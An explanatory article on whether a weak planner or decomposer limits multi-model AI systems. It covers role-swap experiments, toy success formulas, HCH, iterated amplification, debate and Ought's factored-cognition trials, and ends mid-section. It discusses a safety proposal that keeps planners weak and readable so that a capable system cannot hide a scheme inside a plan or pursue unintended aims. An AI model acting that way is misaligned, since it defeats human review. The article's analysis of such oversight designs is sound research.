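# Does a weak task decomposer limit what a multi-model AI system can do?

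## What is a task decomposer, and when is it a bottleneck?

A task decomposer is the part of an AI system that splits a task into smaller ones for other parts to carry out. The parts are usually large language models. Developers build such systems for jobs that are too long or too broad for one model to handle well, and they can use models of different ability to split the task and to carry out the smaller ones. Researchers disagree about how much a weak decomposer limits a system whose other models are strong. The answer matters for the cost of these systems and for some proposals to make them safe.

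Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product in which a lead agent (an agent is a model that uses tools in a loop) plans an investigation and starts several subagents, which search the web in parallel. One of the company's example tasks is to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. A slightly harder task would be to find what share of those directors sit on two or more of those boards. The system would need searches to identify the companies and their directors, a calculation to match names across the lists, count and divide, and a synthesis that states the answer with its date and gaps. The lead agent writes the assignments, collects the findings and decides whether the subagents should search further before it writes the answer.

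A decomposer can list the obvious subtasks and still split the task badly, so that every search succeeds but the answer is wrong. If the assignments don't specify a date, one subagent may report a board's membership as of last spring while another reports current membership. If no subtask distinguishes between two directors who share a name, the count will be too high.

### The roles

A *decomposer* is the model or person that splits a task into subtasks. A *planner* also puts the subtasks in order and may revise them as results come in. An *orchestrator* does all of this, and also assigns each subtask to a worker and combines the answers. A *worker*, also called an executor, solver, specialist or sub-agent, carries out one subtask. "Weak" and "strong" describe how capable any of these is at its role, and a larger model is not necessarily stronger.

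Real systems combine these jobs differently. The orchestrator in *E³-Orch* (2026) does all of them. It sets an intermediate objective, breaks it into interdependent subtasks, picks a worker for each from a pool, integrates the results, and then starts another round or gives its final answer. *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) separates planning from worker selection. Its planner fixes the subtasks and their dependencies from the user's query alone, and a separate matching component chooses the workers, so developers can change the pool without retraining the planner. In a travel example from *PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a planner identifies the dates, destination, party size and budget, then gives an executor subtasks such as searching for flights and comparing hotels. The planner can look at the results and plan again.

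Workers often get little information about the overall task. In *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), they receive their own instructions and the output of earlier steps, but never the original task. They run on gpt-4o-mini, a small model, because each subtask is simple.

Two related designs described in Anthropic's *Building effective agents* have no decomposer of this kind. In routing, a model classifies a request and sends it whole to one destination. In prompt chaining, each model call works on the output of the one before, and if the steps are fixed, the programmer has already decomposed the task. An orchestrator has to work out the subtasks for each new input, so the system's results can depend on how well it splits the task.

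### Why anyone would want a weak planner

Some safety researchers have proposed putting a weak planner in charge of strong models, although a developer who cared only about results would use the best planner available. They worry that a capable system could pursue an aim its users never gave it, and that it would do so by choosing what to do and in what order. They would therefore leave that choice to a planner whose plans and reasons people can read and check before any worker acts. The strong models would do narrow work and see little of the whole task. The planner's weakness gives some further protection, since a model that plans poorly is unlikely to be able to hide a scheme inside a plan.

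Dong and colleagues require their planner to give a tool, its inputs and a short rationale for each step, and to end the plan with the expected outcomes and a way of verifying them. A reader can easily follow a plan in this format, but would find it much harder to establish whether the stated rationale actually produced each step. The researcher Eric Drexler divides the work further in what he calls an open-agency model. Generative models propose diverse plans, separate critics help people choose among them, and other agents carry out the chosen actions in increments, with budgets and accountability. This division does not itself require a weak planner.

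A commenter on *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* doubts that the field will adopt transparent decomposition, and expects developers to train models end to end, using reinforcement learning in complicated environments, until the planning happens inside the model. A large performance penalty for transparent decomposition would make that outcome more likely, so the safety case for decomposition depends on the size of the penalty.

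### Three things "harder" can mean

The claim that decomposition is harder than execution can mean three things, which need separate evidence: models get decomposition wrong more often, it takes more training to learn, or its quality affects the final result more.

Error counts mean little until someone has separated planning errors from execution errors. Early versions of Anthropic's lead agent gave subagents short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then looked into the 2021 automotive chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. This was a planning error, but someone who saw only the subagents' reports might have blamed the subagents. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a planner–executor system can fail: the agent may depart from its plan, or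 it may faithfully carry out a plan that suits the task badly. Error rates also depend on the unit counted, since a plan may go wrong more often than a single step but less often than the whole run of steps.

We can measure how hard decomposition is to learn by how much training, or how large a model, it takes to reach a given standard. If a small model quickly learns to write plans as good as a large model's, decomposition is easy to learn in that setting. But the large model's plans may be poor, in which case the small model's are too.

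A step can be easy and rarely go wrong, yet still have a large influence on the final result. In the question about directors, fixing a single date for all the searches is a trivial decision that a model would seldom miss, but missing it damages every search at once. Matching names across the lists may go wrong repeatedly, but each error moves the final share by only a fraction of a point. Influence determines which component is the bottleneck. A component is the bottleneck if improving it raises the system's success most, while improving the others raises it little.

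### Measuring influence by swapping roles

S(p, w) is the chance that a system completes a task when its planner has capability p and its workers have capability w. The capability loss from a weak planner is S(strong, w) − S(weak, w), the drop in that chance when a weak planner replaces a strong one and the workers stay the same. This loss may differ from one set of workers to another.

A role-swap experiment estimates these quantities. In the simplest case the experimenter takes a weak and a strong model for each role and runs all four combinations on the same tasks. Let WW, SW, WS and SS stand for the four success rates, with the planner's letter first. Then

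- planner effect = ½ [(SW − WW) + (SS − WS)]
- worker effect = ½ [(WS − WW) + (SS − SW)]
- interaction = (SS − WS) − (SW − WW)

Each of the two main effects is the gain from upgrading one role, averaged over both settings of the other. The interaction is the gain from a better planner when the workers are strong minus the gain when they are weak. If it is positive, each upgrade adds more when the other role is already strong, and if it is negative, a strong model in either role partly makes up for a weak one in the other.

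Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, use this calculation under the name of Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among contributors. One of their cases pairs two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-4B and the larger Qwen3.5-27B, on FinanceBench, a set of questions about financial documents. With the small model in both roles the team scored 28.7%. Upgrading only the planner gave 20.0%, upgrading only the worker gave 60.0%, and upgrading both gave 57.3%. The planner effect is −5.7 points, the worker effect +34.3, and the interaction +6.0. A comparison of the all-small team with the all-large one would have shown a gain of 28.6 points and no hint that it came entirely from the workers. The larger model was, if anything, the worse planner of the two, which is a good reason to define weak and strong by performance in the role. (On other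 benchmarks Jiang and colleagues found that the planner mattered more.)

To isolate the planner's effect, everything else about the system has to stay the same. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) call the software around a model the harness: the control loop, tools, memory and rules for retrying. Their survey repeatedly reports that the same model can finish longer tasks in a better harness. If an experiment changed the harness along with the planner, the harness's effect would be mistaken for the planner's. Jiang and colleagues therefore ran every pairing through the same harness, with the same prompt template and tools.

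The number of possible configurations grows quickly with the number of roles and models. *TeamBench* (2026) assigns three models to three roles (planner, executor and verifier) in all 27 possible ways and runs each configuration on 25 tasks. With 25 tasks, a pass rate near 50% varies by about ten percentage points by chance. Main effects are less noisy than any single configuration's pass rate because they average over many configurations. Interactions are differences between differences, and small experiments estimate them poorly.

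### A worked example

A toy model shows how planner and worker ability can combine. Let d be the chance that the plan is sound, q the chance that a worker completes any one step, and n the number of steps. Suppose that success requires a sound plan and every step done correctly, and that the steps fail independently of one another. Then

S = d × qⁿ

Suppose the plan is right with probability d = 0.6, each step succeeds with probability q = 0.95, and there are n = 10 steps. Planning and execution are then about equally likely to fail. The plan fails 40% of the time, and at least one of the ten steps fails about 40% of the time, because 0.95 to the tenth power is 0.60. The whole system succeeds with probability 0.36. Planning looks much weaker than execution only if its 40% failure rate is compared with the 5% rate for a single step.

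Improving the workers to q = 0.99 raises S to 0.54. Improving the planner to d = 0.9 instead also raises S to 0.54, and doing both raises it to 0.81. Neither role is the bottleneck in this case. Perfect workers would still leave S at 0.6, because an unsound plan always fails in this model.

Changing only the number of steps moves the bottleneck:

| Steps | Weak planner, weaker workers | Weak planner, better workers | Better planner, weaker workers | Both better |
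|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| 30 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.67 |

The planner is the bottleneck on a three-step task, but the workers are the bottleneck on a thirty-step task because their small risk of failure recurs at every step. The models have the same abilities in every row, so a finding that "planners matter more" may partly reflect the number of steps in the benchmark's tasks.

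In this example, keeping the planner weak gives up more successes as the workers improve. At ten steps, the weak planner lowers the success rate by 0.18 with the weaker workers (0.54 − 0.36), by 0.27 with the better ones (0.81 − 0.54), and by 0.30 with perfect workers. The proportional loss stays the same, because the weak planner's success rate is always two thirds of the strong planner's (0.6 / 0.9). Anyone who claims that the loss from a weak planner is rising should specify whether the loss is absolute or proportional.

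### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers only one plan, while many real planners can make several attempts. If a system could recognise every unsound plan and draw one independent replacement, the chance of a sound plan would rise from 0.6 to 0.84. Both conditions are hard to meet, since a weak planner may fail to notice its mistake or may repeat it. Replanning does seem to matter in practice. Dong and colleagues found that success rose by roughly 10 to 30 per cent when the planner could remember earlier rounds of the same task.

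A worker may also correct an error by departing from instructions that make no sense, or a checker may catch a bad result before later steps build on it. Either would raise the success rate above d, the formula's ceiling. The assumption that steps fail independently is also doubtful. If half of all tasks are easy enough that workers never fail and the other half give q = 0.9, the average reliability is still 0.95, but the workers complete all ten steps in 67% of tasks, rather than the 60% that independence would imply.

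The simple formula's most serious omission is that q depends on the plan. A planner determines how many subtasks there are, how large each one is and how clearly its instructions define it, so a better planner can make the same workers more reliable. Suppose the planner with d = 0.9 also writes clearer assignments, which raise q from 0.95 to 0.97. Success then rises from 0.36 to 0.66, a gain of 0.30 instead of the 0.18 that the formula gave. A role-swap experiment attributes the whole gain to the planner, which is correct for measuring the capability cost. But it also means that when a log shows many failed steps, the cause may still be bad planning.

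The system must also combine the subtask results into a final answer. In *ClawArena-Team* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage subagents, only the combined answer is scored, and a main agent that faithfully passes on correct reports can still fail. One could add a factor c to the product for the chance of combining good results correctly. If the weak planner also combines the results, as an orchestrator does, its weakness affects two factors in the product.

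### Two baselines

The capability cost compares a system with the same system under a strong planner. A developer may also want to compare the system with the strong model working alone, since a system held back by a weak planner can still beat that model. With a weak planner and the better workers, the system has a success rate of 0.54, which is 0.27 lower than with a strong planner. If the strong model alone would succeed at a rate of 0.50, the system is still worth building. If the strong model's rate would be 0.70, the system does worse than that model with the weak planner, but would do better with a strong one, at 0.81.

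In Anthropic's best-known result, a team with Claude Opus 4 in the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on the company's internal research evaluation. The stronger model was the planner, so the result doesn't show how much a weak planner would hurt performance. It also doesn't separate the effect of dividing the work from the effect of using more tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). Anthropic reports that multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chats.

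*TeamBench* allows both kinds of comparison. In a reanalysis of its runs, *Global Coherence* (2026) finds that removing the planner from a team lowers the pass rate by 11 to 14 points. The team also outscores a single agent that has the full task specification, by 35.4% to 15.9%, but mostly because single agents often don't write the sign-off that the grader expects from a verifier. When those cases count as passes, the scores are 36.0% and 31.1%, a difference that could well be due to chance. The planner therefore helped a team whose members each held only part of the specification, but that team was barely better than one agent that held all of it. Removing a planner is also a harsher change than weakening one, so the 11 to 14 points do not measure the effect of a weaker one.

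*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) takes its title from a comparison with a large model working alone, but one of its experiments pairs orchestrators of two sizes with sub-agents of three sizes, which is relevant to how much performance a team loses with a weak planner. Two baselines matter for the safety proposal: a team with a strong planner and a strong model working alone. A developer who gives up a strong planner loses the better of these options, so the performance lost to the restriction is the gap between the weakly planned team and that better option.

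## Can a weak decomposer direct strong workers in principle?

Role-swap experiments measure how much a weak planner lowers performance for particular models and tasks. A more general question is how capable a decomposer must be if it can ask unlimited subquestions. The most hopeful answer comes from research on factored cognition, which tries to solve hard problems through many small pieces of work that each need little context. On this view, a fairly ordinary decomposer could direct the solution of almost any problem if it can always make the problem a little smaller.

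### Humans consulting HCH

In 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described an idealised arrangement he called HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". A person named Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had such a machine. Hugh is therefore consulting copies of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on down a tree.

Every copy can follow the same policy. If he can answer his question directly, he does. Otherwise he splits it into subquestions, asks the machine each one and combines the answers. If Hugh is asked to prove a conjecture, he might see that it would follow from three lemmas and pass those on. The copy who receives one of the lemmas may not see how to prove it either, but may see three simpler lemmas that would imply it. Eventually a copy receives a statement he can prove immediately, and the copies above him combine the proofs they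 get back until Hugh can prove the conjecture.

This works only if each subquestion is smaller than the question it came from. If Hugh passes his question on unchanged, every copy does the same and nobody ever answers. If the subquestions form a loop, the description doesn't determine HCH's answer, since several sets of answers may fit it.

Even a modest version, a ten-level tree in which each person works for one day and asks ten subquestions, would take about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. One optimistic guess is that such a tree could get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity. Christiano has explained why this would be hard, using the example of writing a good textbook on general relativity. One day may be too short for anyone to learn the theory, so the tree's members would have to write correct sentences about something that none of them understands.

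### Iterated amplification

Amplification is a single step of this process, in which a person and a system together answer a question the system couldn't answer alone. Suppose a question-answering system can't answer whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. A person could ask it how chemists measure solubility, then how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams), then how much sugar (2 kilograms), and conclude that sugar is nearly six times as soluble.

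Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned repeated amplification into a training method. It has a decomposer H, meant to be a human expert, and a model X that answers questions. Four processes run in parallel:

1. H takes a question, puts several subquestions to X and composes an answer from the replies.
2. Another model, H′, learns to imitate H's part: choosing the subquestions and combining the replies.
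3. H′ and X answer many more questions in the same way, which saves H's time.
4. X trains on these questions and answers until it can give the answers alone.

At first X replies at random, so H can answer only what H already knows. X learns those answers. H can then use X to answer questions one step harder, X learns to answer these directly, and the range of questions X can answer widens. If all goes well, X ends up approximating a very large tree of copies of H without running the tree. But X doesn't have to follow the tree's steps and may find different shortcuts, so reading H's decompositions wouldn't show how the trained X reaches its answers.

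The decomposer, H, stays the same while the worker, X, becomes stronger. (Once X is capable enough, H could also ask it to suggest the subquestions, but then H is no longer the only decomposer.) Christiano and colleagues require only that H with several copies of X does better than one copy of X, even if the collaboration is inefficient. If ten copies working together do 10% better than one, X can still learn from the result, and the next round starts from a better X.

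### A threshold or a gradual loss

If this works, a weak decomposer needn't hold strong workers back in proportion to its weakness. A decomposer that can always produce some improvement will eventually reach any level of difficulty, and a better one will only get there sooner. But if the improvement stops at some level, further rounds won't help.

Christiano calls such a barrier an obstruction. It divides all possible systems into a lower and an upper group, where amplification cannot make any system in the lower group as good as one in the upper group. In his example, a person's brain holds a random rule that assigns yes or no to every string of ones and zeros, and the only way to consult the rule is to read a string to that person at one digit per second. If each round of amplification lasts 100 seconds, nobody can find out what the rule gives for a 101-digit string, however many copies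 and rounds there are.

A decomposer's skill could affect both whether a system can answer a question and how many worker calls it needs. Suppose the decomposer always splits a question into two, each r times as difficult as the original, and the workers can answer any question of difficulty 1 or less. For a question of difficulty 100, a decomposer with r = 0.5 needs 7 levels of splitting and 128 worker calls. One with r = 0.9 needs 44 levels and about 18 trillion calls. With r = 1, the questions never get easier, so no number of calls is enough.

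With unlimited calls, the system's success depends only on whether r is below 1. Real systems can make only a limited number of calls, which makes the loss gradual. A limit of 1,000 calls allows nine levels of splitting, so the hardest question the system can answer has difficulty 512 at r = 0.5, about 25 at r = 0.7 and only 2.6 at r = 0.9. The threshold claim is therefore compatible with a large loss of capability that grows smoothly as r approaches 1 in any practical system.

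Stronger workers help the weaker decomposer most. If the workers can answer questions of difficulty 50 instead of 1, the decomposer with r = 0.9 needs 128 calls instead of 18 trillion for the question of difficulty 100. But the decomposer with r = 1 gains nothing until the workers can answer the original question themselves.

All of this assumes that the splits are correct. A tree with 128 leaves has 127 splits, and if each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all are right is 28%.

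It is an open question whether people are above the threshold for every kind of reasoning. Christiano suggests in *Towards formalizing universality* that amplification will probably scale only if a large enough group of people could together get through any piece of reasoning, however complicated. Similarly, *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* lists among the method's key assumptions that at least some human experts can keep applying amplification until they reach arbitrarily high capabilities.

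People who each follow a few simple rules can together run any computer program, by passing its data between them and carrying out one instruction at a time. So if some program solves a problem, a tree of people can solve it too. This seems to favour a low threshold, but somebody has to find the program, and being able to run it doesn't help with that.

### A very hard problem with a trivial split

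Some hard problems can be split without any insight. A quantified Boolean formula is a statement about true-or-false variables, each introduced by "for every" or "there is", such as "for every x there is a y such that x and y differ".

One rule is enough to split any such formula. The decomposer makes two copies, with the first variable set to true in one and false in the other, and asks whether each copy holds. The original formula holds if both copies do when the variable came with "for every", or if at least one does when it came with "there is".

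In the example, the rule first sets x to true, leaving the question of whether some y differs from true. Setting y to true fails and setting it to false works, so the answer is yes. The same reasoning applies when x is false, with the values reversed. Both copies hold, so the whole formula is true.

Reversing the order gives "there is a y such that every x differs from it". The rule now sets y first. If y is true, the condition fails when x is true, and if y is false, it fails when x is false, so the formula is false. The decomposer reaches the right answer both times without understanding why the order matters.

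Evaluating these formulas is among the hardest problems in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Any problem in the class, including perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns, can be translated mechanically into a formula of this kind. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) points out that PSPACE is also the class of problems that recursion of polynomial depth can solve, and amplification is a recursion of this sort. In theory, then, a decomposer that knows one rule can direct the solution of extremely hard problems.

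The drawback is the number of leaves, which can reach 2ⁿ for a formula with n variables. Twenty variables give up to about a million leaves, which a computer can handle easily. Fifty give up to about 10¹⁵, which would take about two weeks at a billion leaves per second. A hundred variables could take about forty trillion years at the same rate.

Capable workers can reduce the number of calls by answering whole subtrees. If they can evaluate any formula of up to 90 variables directly, a formula with 100 variables takes only 1,024 calls. But the trivial decomposer adds little to what they can do, because each further variable doubles the number of calls. A million calls let them handle only twenty more variables. The decomposer also doesn't reduce the accuracy it needs from the workers. If each of the 1,024 answers is right with probability 0.999, there is a 36% chance that all of them are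 right, although some mistakes do no harm because another branch already settles the result.

The formula example shows that, for one class of problems, a decomposition exists and a very weak decomposer can find it. But it gives no reason to expect the amount of computation to be practical, and most tasks that people care about don't come as a list of variables to fix one by one.

### Debate

Irving and colleagues avoid the full tree by having two strong models choose a path through it in a debate. One model picks values for the "there is" variables to try to make the formula true, and its opponent picks values for the "for every" variables to try to make it false. After a hundred moves, a judge checks a single assignment of values. The result is correct if both models play perfectly. The same approach works for every problem in PSPACE, with a judge that needs only polynomial time.

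To play perfectly, a model must always choose the right branch, which in effect requires knowing which subformulas are true. The theorem is therefore encouraging about what weak judges can do, but it doesn't extend to weak decomposers, because the strong models decide how to divide the question. Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results only as analogies, and they don't expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE.

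They also compare debate with amplification using the example of a human who is choosing a holiday destination and can compare only two places at a time. In a debate, one model names a place and the other names a better one if it can, so two statements are enough. An amplification tree needs a knockout tournament, which takes twenty rounds for a million destinations. They think debate has an advantage when it is too hard for a human to find the subquestions that would expose a wrong answer. They suggest that amplification could gain the same advantage if developers trained the model that asks the questions to work against the model that answers them. That would make the questioner stronger, so here too the decomposer would no longer be weak.

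### The 2018 experiment

Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five artificial tasks. They replaced the human expert with an algorithm they wrote for each task, and counted how often training called it.

| Task | What the model has to answer | How the algorithm splits the question | Calls to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where an element ends up after up to 63 repetitions of a shuffle | Do half the repetitions, then the other half | 7,000 |
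| Sequential assignments | The value of a variable defined through other variables | Look up the definition and evaluate the two variables in it | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all strings that match a pattern | Fill the first blank with 0 and then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |
| Union find | The label of the group to which a point belongs | Find a point on the way to the labelled one and ask about that | 20,000 |
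| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network | Find the next point on the route and ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |

The questions started small and got harder each time X correctly predicted at least 85% of the answers in its training set, eventually reaching sizes such as networks of 64 points and shuffles of 64 elements. Amplification solved all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown compared with an identical model trained directly on correct answers, and it used about twice as much computation per question.

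Direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers. Amplification used no correct answers to the questions themselves, although the algorithm could look up elementary facts, such as where one application of the shuffle sends an element. Running the decompositions directly would have been inefficient on every task, so X had learned to answer without working through most of the tree of subquestions. This is evidence that when a valid decomposition is available, training can save computation by compressing much of the recursive work into one model.

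The experiment provides no evidence that anyone can find such decompositions. The wildcard task uses the same trick as the formula example, with addition in place of "both" and "at least one", and the researchers knew all five splits before training began. They say the experiments do not show whether humans can decompose interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy decompositions those tasks would need.

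They still expect decompositions to be much easier to learn than whole tasks in realistic settings too, because decomposing a task is "strictly easier" than solving it without X's help. They are right that decomposing need not be harder than solving, since someone who can solve a task alone never has to find a clever split. But the method is useful only if decomposing is much easier, and the argument doesn't show how much easier it is.

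OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives an example where the difference could be small. To defend a network of servers and routers, a person might consider attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two could interact. Two components form only one pair, but a hundred form 4,950, and an attack may involve more than two components. To choose which combinations deserve a subquestion, the decomposer needs to know a lot about how attackers work.

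Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a related objection in a critique published by MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Christiano had offered AlphaGo, the superhuman Go program, as a model of amplification. Yudkowsky answers that AlphaGo relies on tree search, an algorithm that people already understood and can run repeatedly, building in the results of earlier searches. The five tasks of 2018 also came with algorithms of this kind, but nobody has written one for designing a transit system or running a research programme.

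### When finding the split is most of the work

A good split can exist even when a weak decomposer can't find it, as in the problem of finding the distance between two points in a network. The best place to divide a long route is its midpoint, which leaves two problems half the size. In a network of 64 points, no shortest route has more than 63 steps, so six rounds of halving produce at most 64 final subproblems. But to identify the midpoint of the shortest route, the decomposer must already know a lot about the distances.

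A decomposer without this knowledge could try every point as the midpoint. With 62 candidates and two subquestions for each, it would generate more than three trillion questions over six rounds. Ordinary route-finding algorithms avoid this by storing and reusing distances, but a decomposer that did the same would already have a method for solving the problem. In the 2018 experiment, the algorithm queried X for the next point on the route and compared X's suggestion with another one, so the knowledge gradually built up in the worker.

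Some tasks are easier to do than to divide. A fluent reader can tell at a glance whether one sentence contradicts another. Breaking that judgement into steps that people could follow without using their own feel for the language would require a theory of how phrases combine into meanings, which linguists have spent decades trying to work out.

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that people are generally bad at factoring problems, meaning splitting them into subproblems, and that a safety method that depends on it is therefore unlikely to work. He described his argument as a deliberately one-sided statement of his intuitions. He agreed that some problems factor well, and gave production lines and competitive markets for interchangeable goods as examples. But a general method has to keep splitting subproblems into smaller ones, and he claimed that a single subproblem that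 humans can't factor is enough to make it fail.

Wentworth's main evidence came from ordinary working life. Companies struggle to divide cognitive work even when most employees are trying to help, because good coordination and clear interfaces between people are scarce. He also cited experiments by Ought, a research organisation that had people divide up problems in this way. One of his examples resembles a weak decomposer with a strong worker. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve but knows little law, while the lawyer knows the law but little about what the contract should achieve. Wentworth expects an owner who is also a legal expert to write a much better contract than the two of them together, and says he has seen the same pattern with product designers and engineers.

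An engineer who agreed with him said that on teams of about ten, everyone had to keep explaining things to everyone else, because the solution to a problem often lay in someone else's part of the project. Sometimes the best way to fix a problem with a laser was to change an algorithm, and sometimes a problem with a chip disappeared once someone saw that the users needed something slightly different. A decomposer that had assigned the laser and the algorithm to separate workers would have had no reason to connect them until the work was under way. The engineer thought the project would have collapsed if the ten people had been replaced with a hundred who each spent a tenth of the time on it.

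These examples are evidence that a good decomposition can be hard to find, not that none exists. One may have existed in each case, but people found it late, and only because someone understood several parts of the problem at once. The examples also come from memory rather than from controlled comparisons.

### Do human organisations tell us anything about HCH?

Wei Dai, who is sceptical of HCH, replied that the comparison with companies may mislead. Economists usually explain inefficiency in organisations by assuming that the participants have different interests. For example, an employee may exaggerate a contribution or hide a mistake to get credit. Copies of one person who share a goal would have no reason to do this, and in HCH their labour is free. Christiano and colleagues had similarly argued in 2018 that all the copies of X train only to answer the question in front of them, so nobody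 has to manage incentives or office politics.

Wentworth answered that working out who contributed what is hard even for people who want the same thing. He had worked at start-ups with about twenty employees whose goals were basically aligned, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. Another participant described a shared house during the pandemic. The housemates trusted one another completely, yet they spent hours each week negotiating rules about infection risk until they began to charge one dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. With the price, each person could see how much a risk mattered to the others, which they could not see from goodwill alone.

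Dai's point removes part of Wentworth's evidence, since some of the trouble in companies must come from conflicting interests. But a decomposer can share a worker's goals without knowing which facts the worker will need, and the problem in the engineer's example can arise without any conflict of interest. The reply that labour is free is stronger in theory than in practice, because the number of calls can grow exponentially.

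Large trees might also select for bad answers. Wentworth worried that a claim could pass from level to level because it is persuasive, whether or not it is true. In the tree of 1.1 billion people described earlier, if only one person in a million produced such a claim, about 1,100 such claims would compete for attention on the way up.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, added that a developer who uses one model for every position in HCH has to work out a good protocol for cooperation only once, whereas a company has to train each employee. Wentworth accepted this, but thought that proposals which rely on it should say so and that researchers should test it on people. Shah also noted that a hundred rounds of amplification with two subquestions each would approximate an organisation of 2¹⁰⁰ members, which could use strategies that no human organisation can. Wentworth replied that bureaucracies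 seem to get worse as they grow, so he saw no particular reason to expect improvement at sizes nobody has seen.

Another defence is that the decomposer at the top needn't be weak. Each round of training could improve both the model that splits questions and the one that answers them, and after many rounds both might be far more capable than a person. This could overcome an obstacle that stops human decomposers, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to keep the decomposer weak for safety.

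### Unfactorable pieces and strong workers

A subproblem that nobody can factor does less harm when a single worker can solve it whole. In HCH, every worker is a person with limited time, so no worker can solve a piece that needs one person to think for a month. A system with strong workers can give the whole piece to one of them. Its decomposer only has to divide the task into pieces that those workers can manage, which is a much weaker requirement than dividing it into pieces that a person could do in a day. Wentworth's claim that one bad subproblem breaks the method is therefore less of a problem for such a system than for HCH.

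The safety proposals lose some of this advantage because they keep workers' jobs narrow. A worker given a large, undivided piece of the task also gets much of the context, and decides for itself what to do and in what order. If the piece can't be divided, the developer can either let the worker make those decisions or give up the task.

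## What happened when people divided hard tasks into small pieces?

Ought, the organisation whose experiments Wentworth cited, spent several years testing factored cognition with people. Its *Factored Cognition* describes a tree much like HCH, in which each person has fifteen minutes and can hand tasks to up to 100 copies of themselves. Ought wanted to know which questions such a tree could not answer.

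Volunteers can build only the top of such a tree. In Ought's first experiments, the same people both split the tasks and answered the pieces, so it is hard to tell which step caused a failure.

### Reading questions in Mosaic

By July 2018 Ought had two prototypes. Patchwork, a command-line program, was designed to support several users and extensive automation. Mosaic was a web app for building trees of questions and subquestions, which Ought had tried only informally, with one user at a time (Ought, 2018). Ought planned a test in which a manager would distribute work to about five people. It wanted to learn how much harder decomposition is when each person sees only one piece than when one person does the whole breakdown. Distributing the work by hand proved harder than Ought expected, so it built an automatic scheduler. The results it published from the next experiments don't compare the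 two conditions.

In late 2018 Ought ran seven one-hour sessions with Mosaic, each with seven to ten participants from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations. In six sessions they worked on SAT reading questions (the SAT is an American college entrance test). Each participant saw one workspace at a time, with a single question or subquestion, and in most sessions had 90 seconds to answer it or split it further.

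One person needs five to ten minutes for such a question, but the groups needed at least one to two hours, so they solved only a few of those they attempted. Ought believed the groups could have solved many or all of the questions with more time, and described factored cognition as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

Much of the twelvefold slowdown may have come from the rules. Ought suspected that the 90-second limit caused frantic activity and made the problems harder than necessary. It came to prefer limits on how much participants could read and write in each workspace, such as 400 characters each way. The participants also hadn't agreed on basic habits, such as whether to use all the time allotted to a subquestion or hand some back.

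Ought's remedy for the slow trees was to add "oracles", users with full background information and unlimited time, who would directly answer any subquestion that people could clearly decompose. The other participants could then concentrate on the splits they were unsure about. This resembles half of a role-swap experiment, because if most of the workers are nearly perfect, a failure probably comes from the decomposition. But Ought was still introducing oracles when it reported on these seven sessions.

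Decomposition was much easier when somebody already knew the procedure. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, built Affable, a successor to Patchwork that reuses what people have done before. He used it to evaluate expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language. After he worked through two small expressions by answering questions, Affable could evaluate every later expression without human help. Elkins was following a known algorithm, whereas the participants in Mosaic had to invent a way to divide up a reading question.

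### Ten minutes on a stranger's program

In Ought's other experiment, Relay, participants took turns working on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that usually require a computer program. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor, then passed both to the next player. Ben Goldhaber, who ran the experiment, wanted to see what strategies people would come up with if they didn't have to split the problem into subquestions.

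Ought reported that 98 people signed up and made 281 attempts on 40 problems, spending about 47 hours in total. They solved four of the problems.

The success rate was low partly because the players spent little time on each problem. They spent 47 hours on 40 problems, an average of 70 minutes each, and 15 of the problems had fewer than five attempts, or less than 50 minutes of work. The organisers expected a lone player to need between 20 and 90 minutes for a problem, so many would have gone unsolved even if passing them between players had taken no time. Ought also pointed out that some of the players couldn't have solved these problems alone either.

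Passing a problem from one player to the next took a lot of time. Some players opened a ten-page document with no clear next step and spent most of their turn reading it. In the longest chain, which had 41 players, one faulty line of code remained at the end because the program had become too complicated to check in ten minutes.

Players made more progress when someone before them had left a self-contained job. On one problem about prime numbers, an earlier player had noted that the program needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime. The next player could write this test in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. Ought also found it helpful when players spent part of their turn preparing the next one, wrote tests for the parts of the program, and kept a list that marked which tasks were ready to start.

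The relay results are weak evidence about decomposers, although Wentworth took them as confirmation that people factor problems badly. Every player inherited a plan, could change it and also had to carry it out. In most multi-model systems, a single planner follows the task from beginning to end, so it doesn't have to reconstruct a stranger's reasoning from notes every ten minutes, as the players did.

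### From doing the task to judging the answer

In March 2019 Ought switched from factored generation, in which participants broke down tasks, to factored evaluation, in which they broke down the evaluation of answers. For example, instead of listing all the nouns in a sentence, a participant might decide whether "dog" or "cat" was the better answer.

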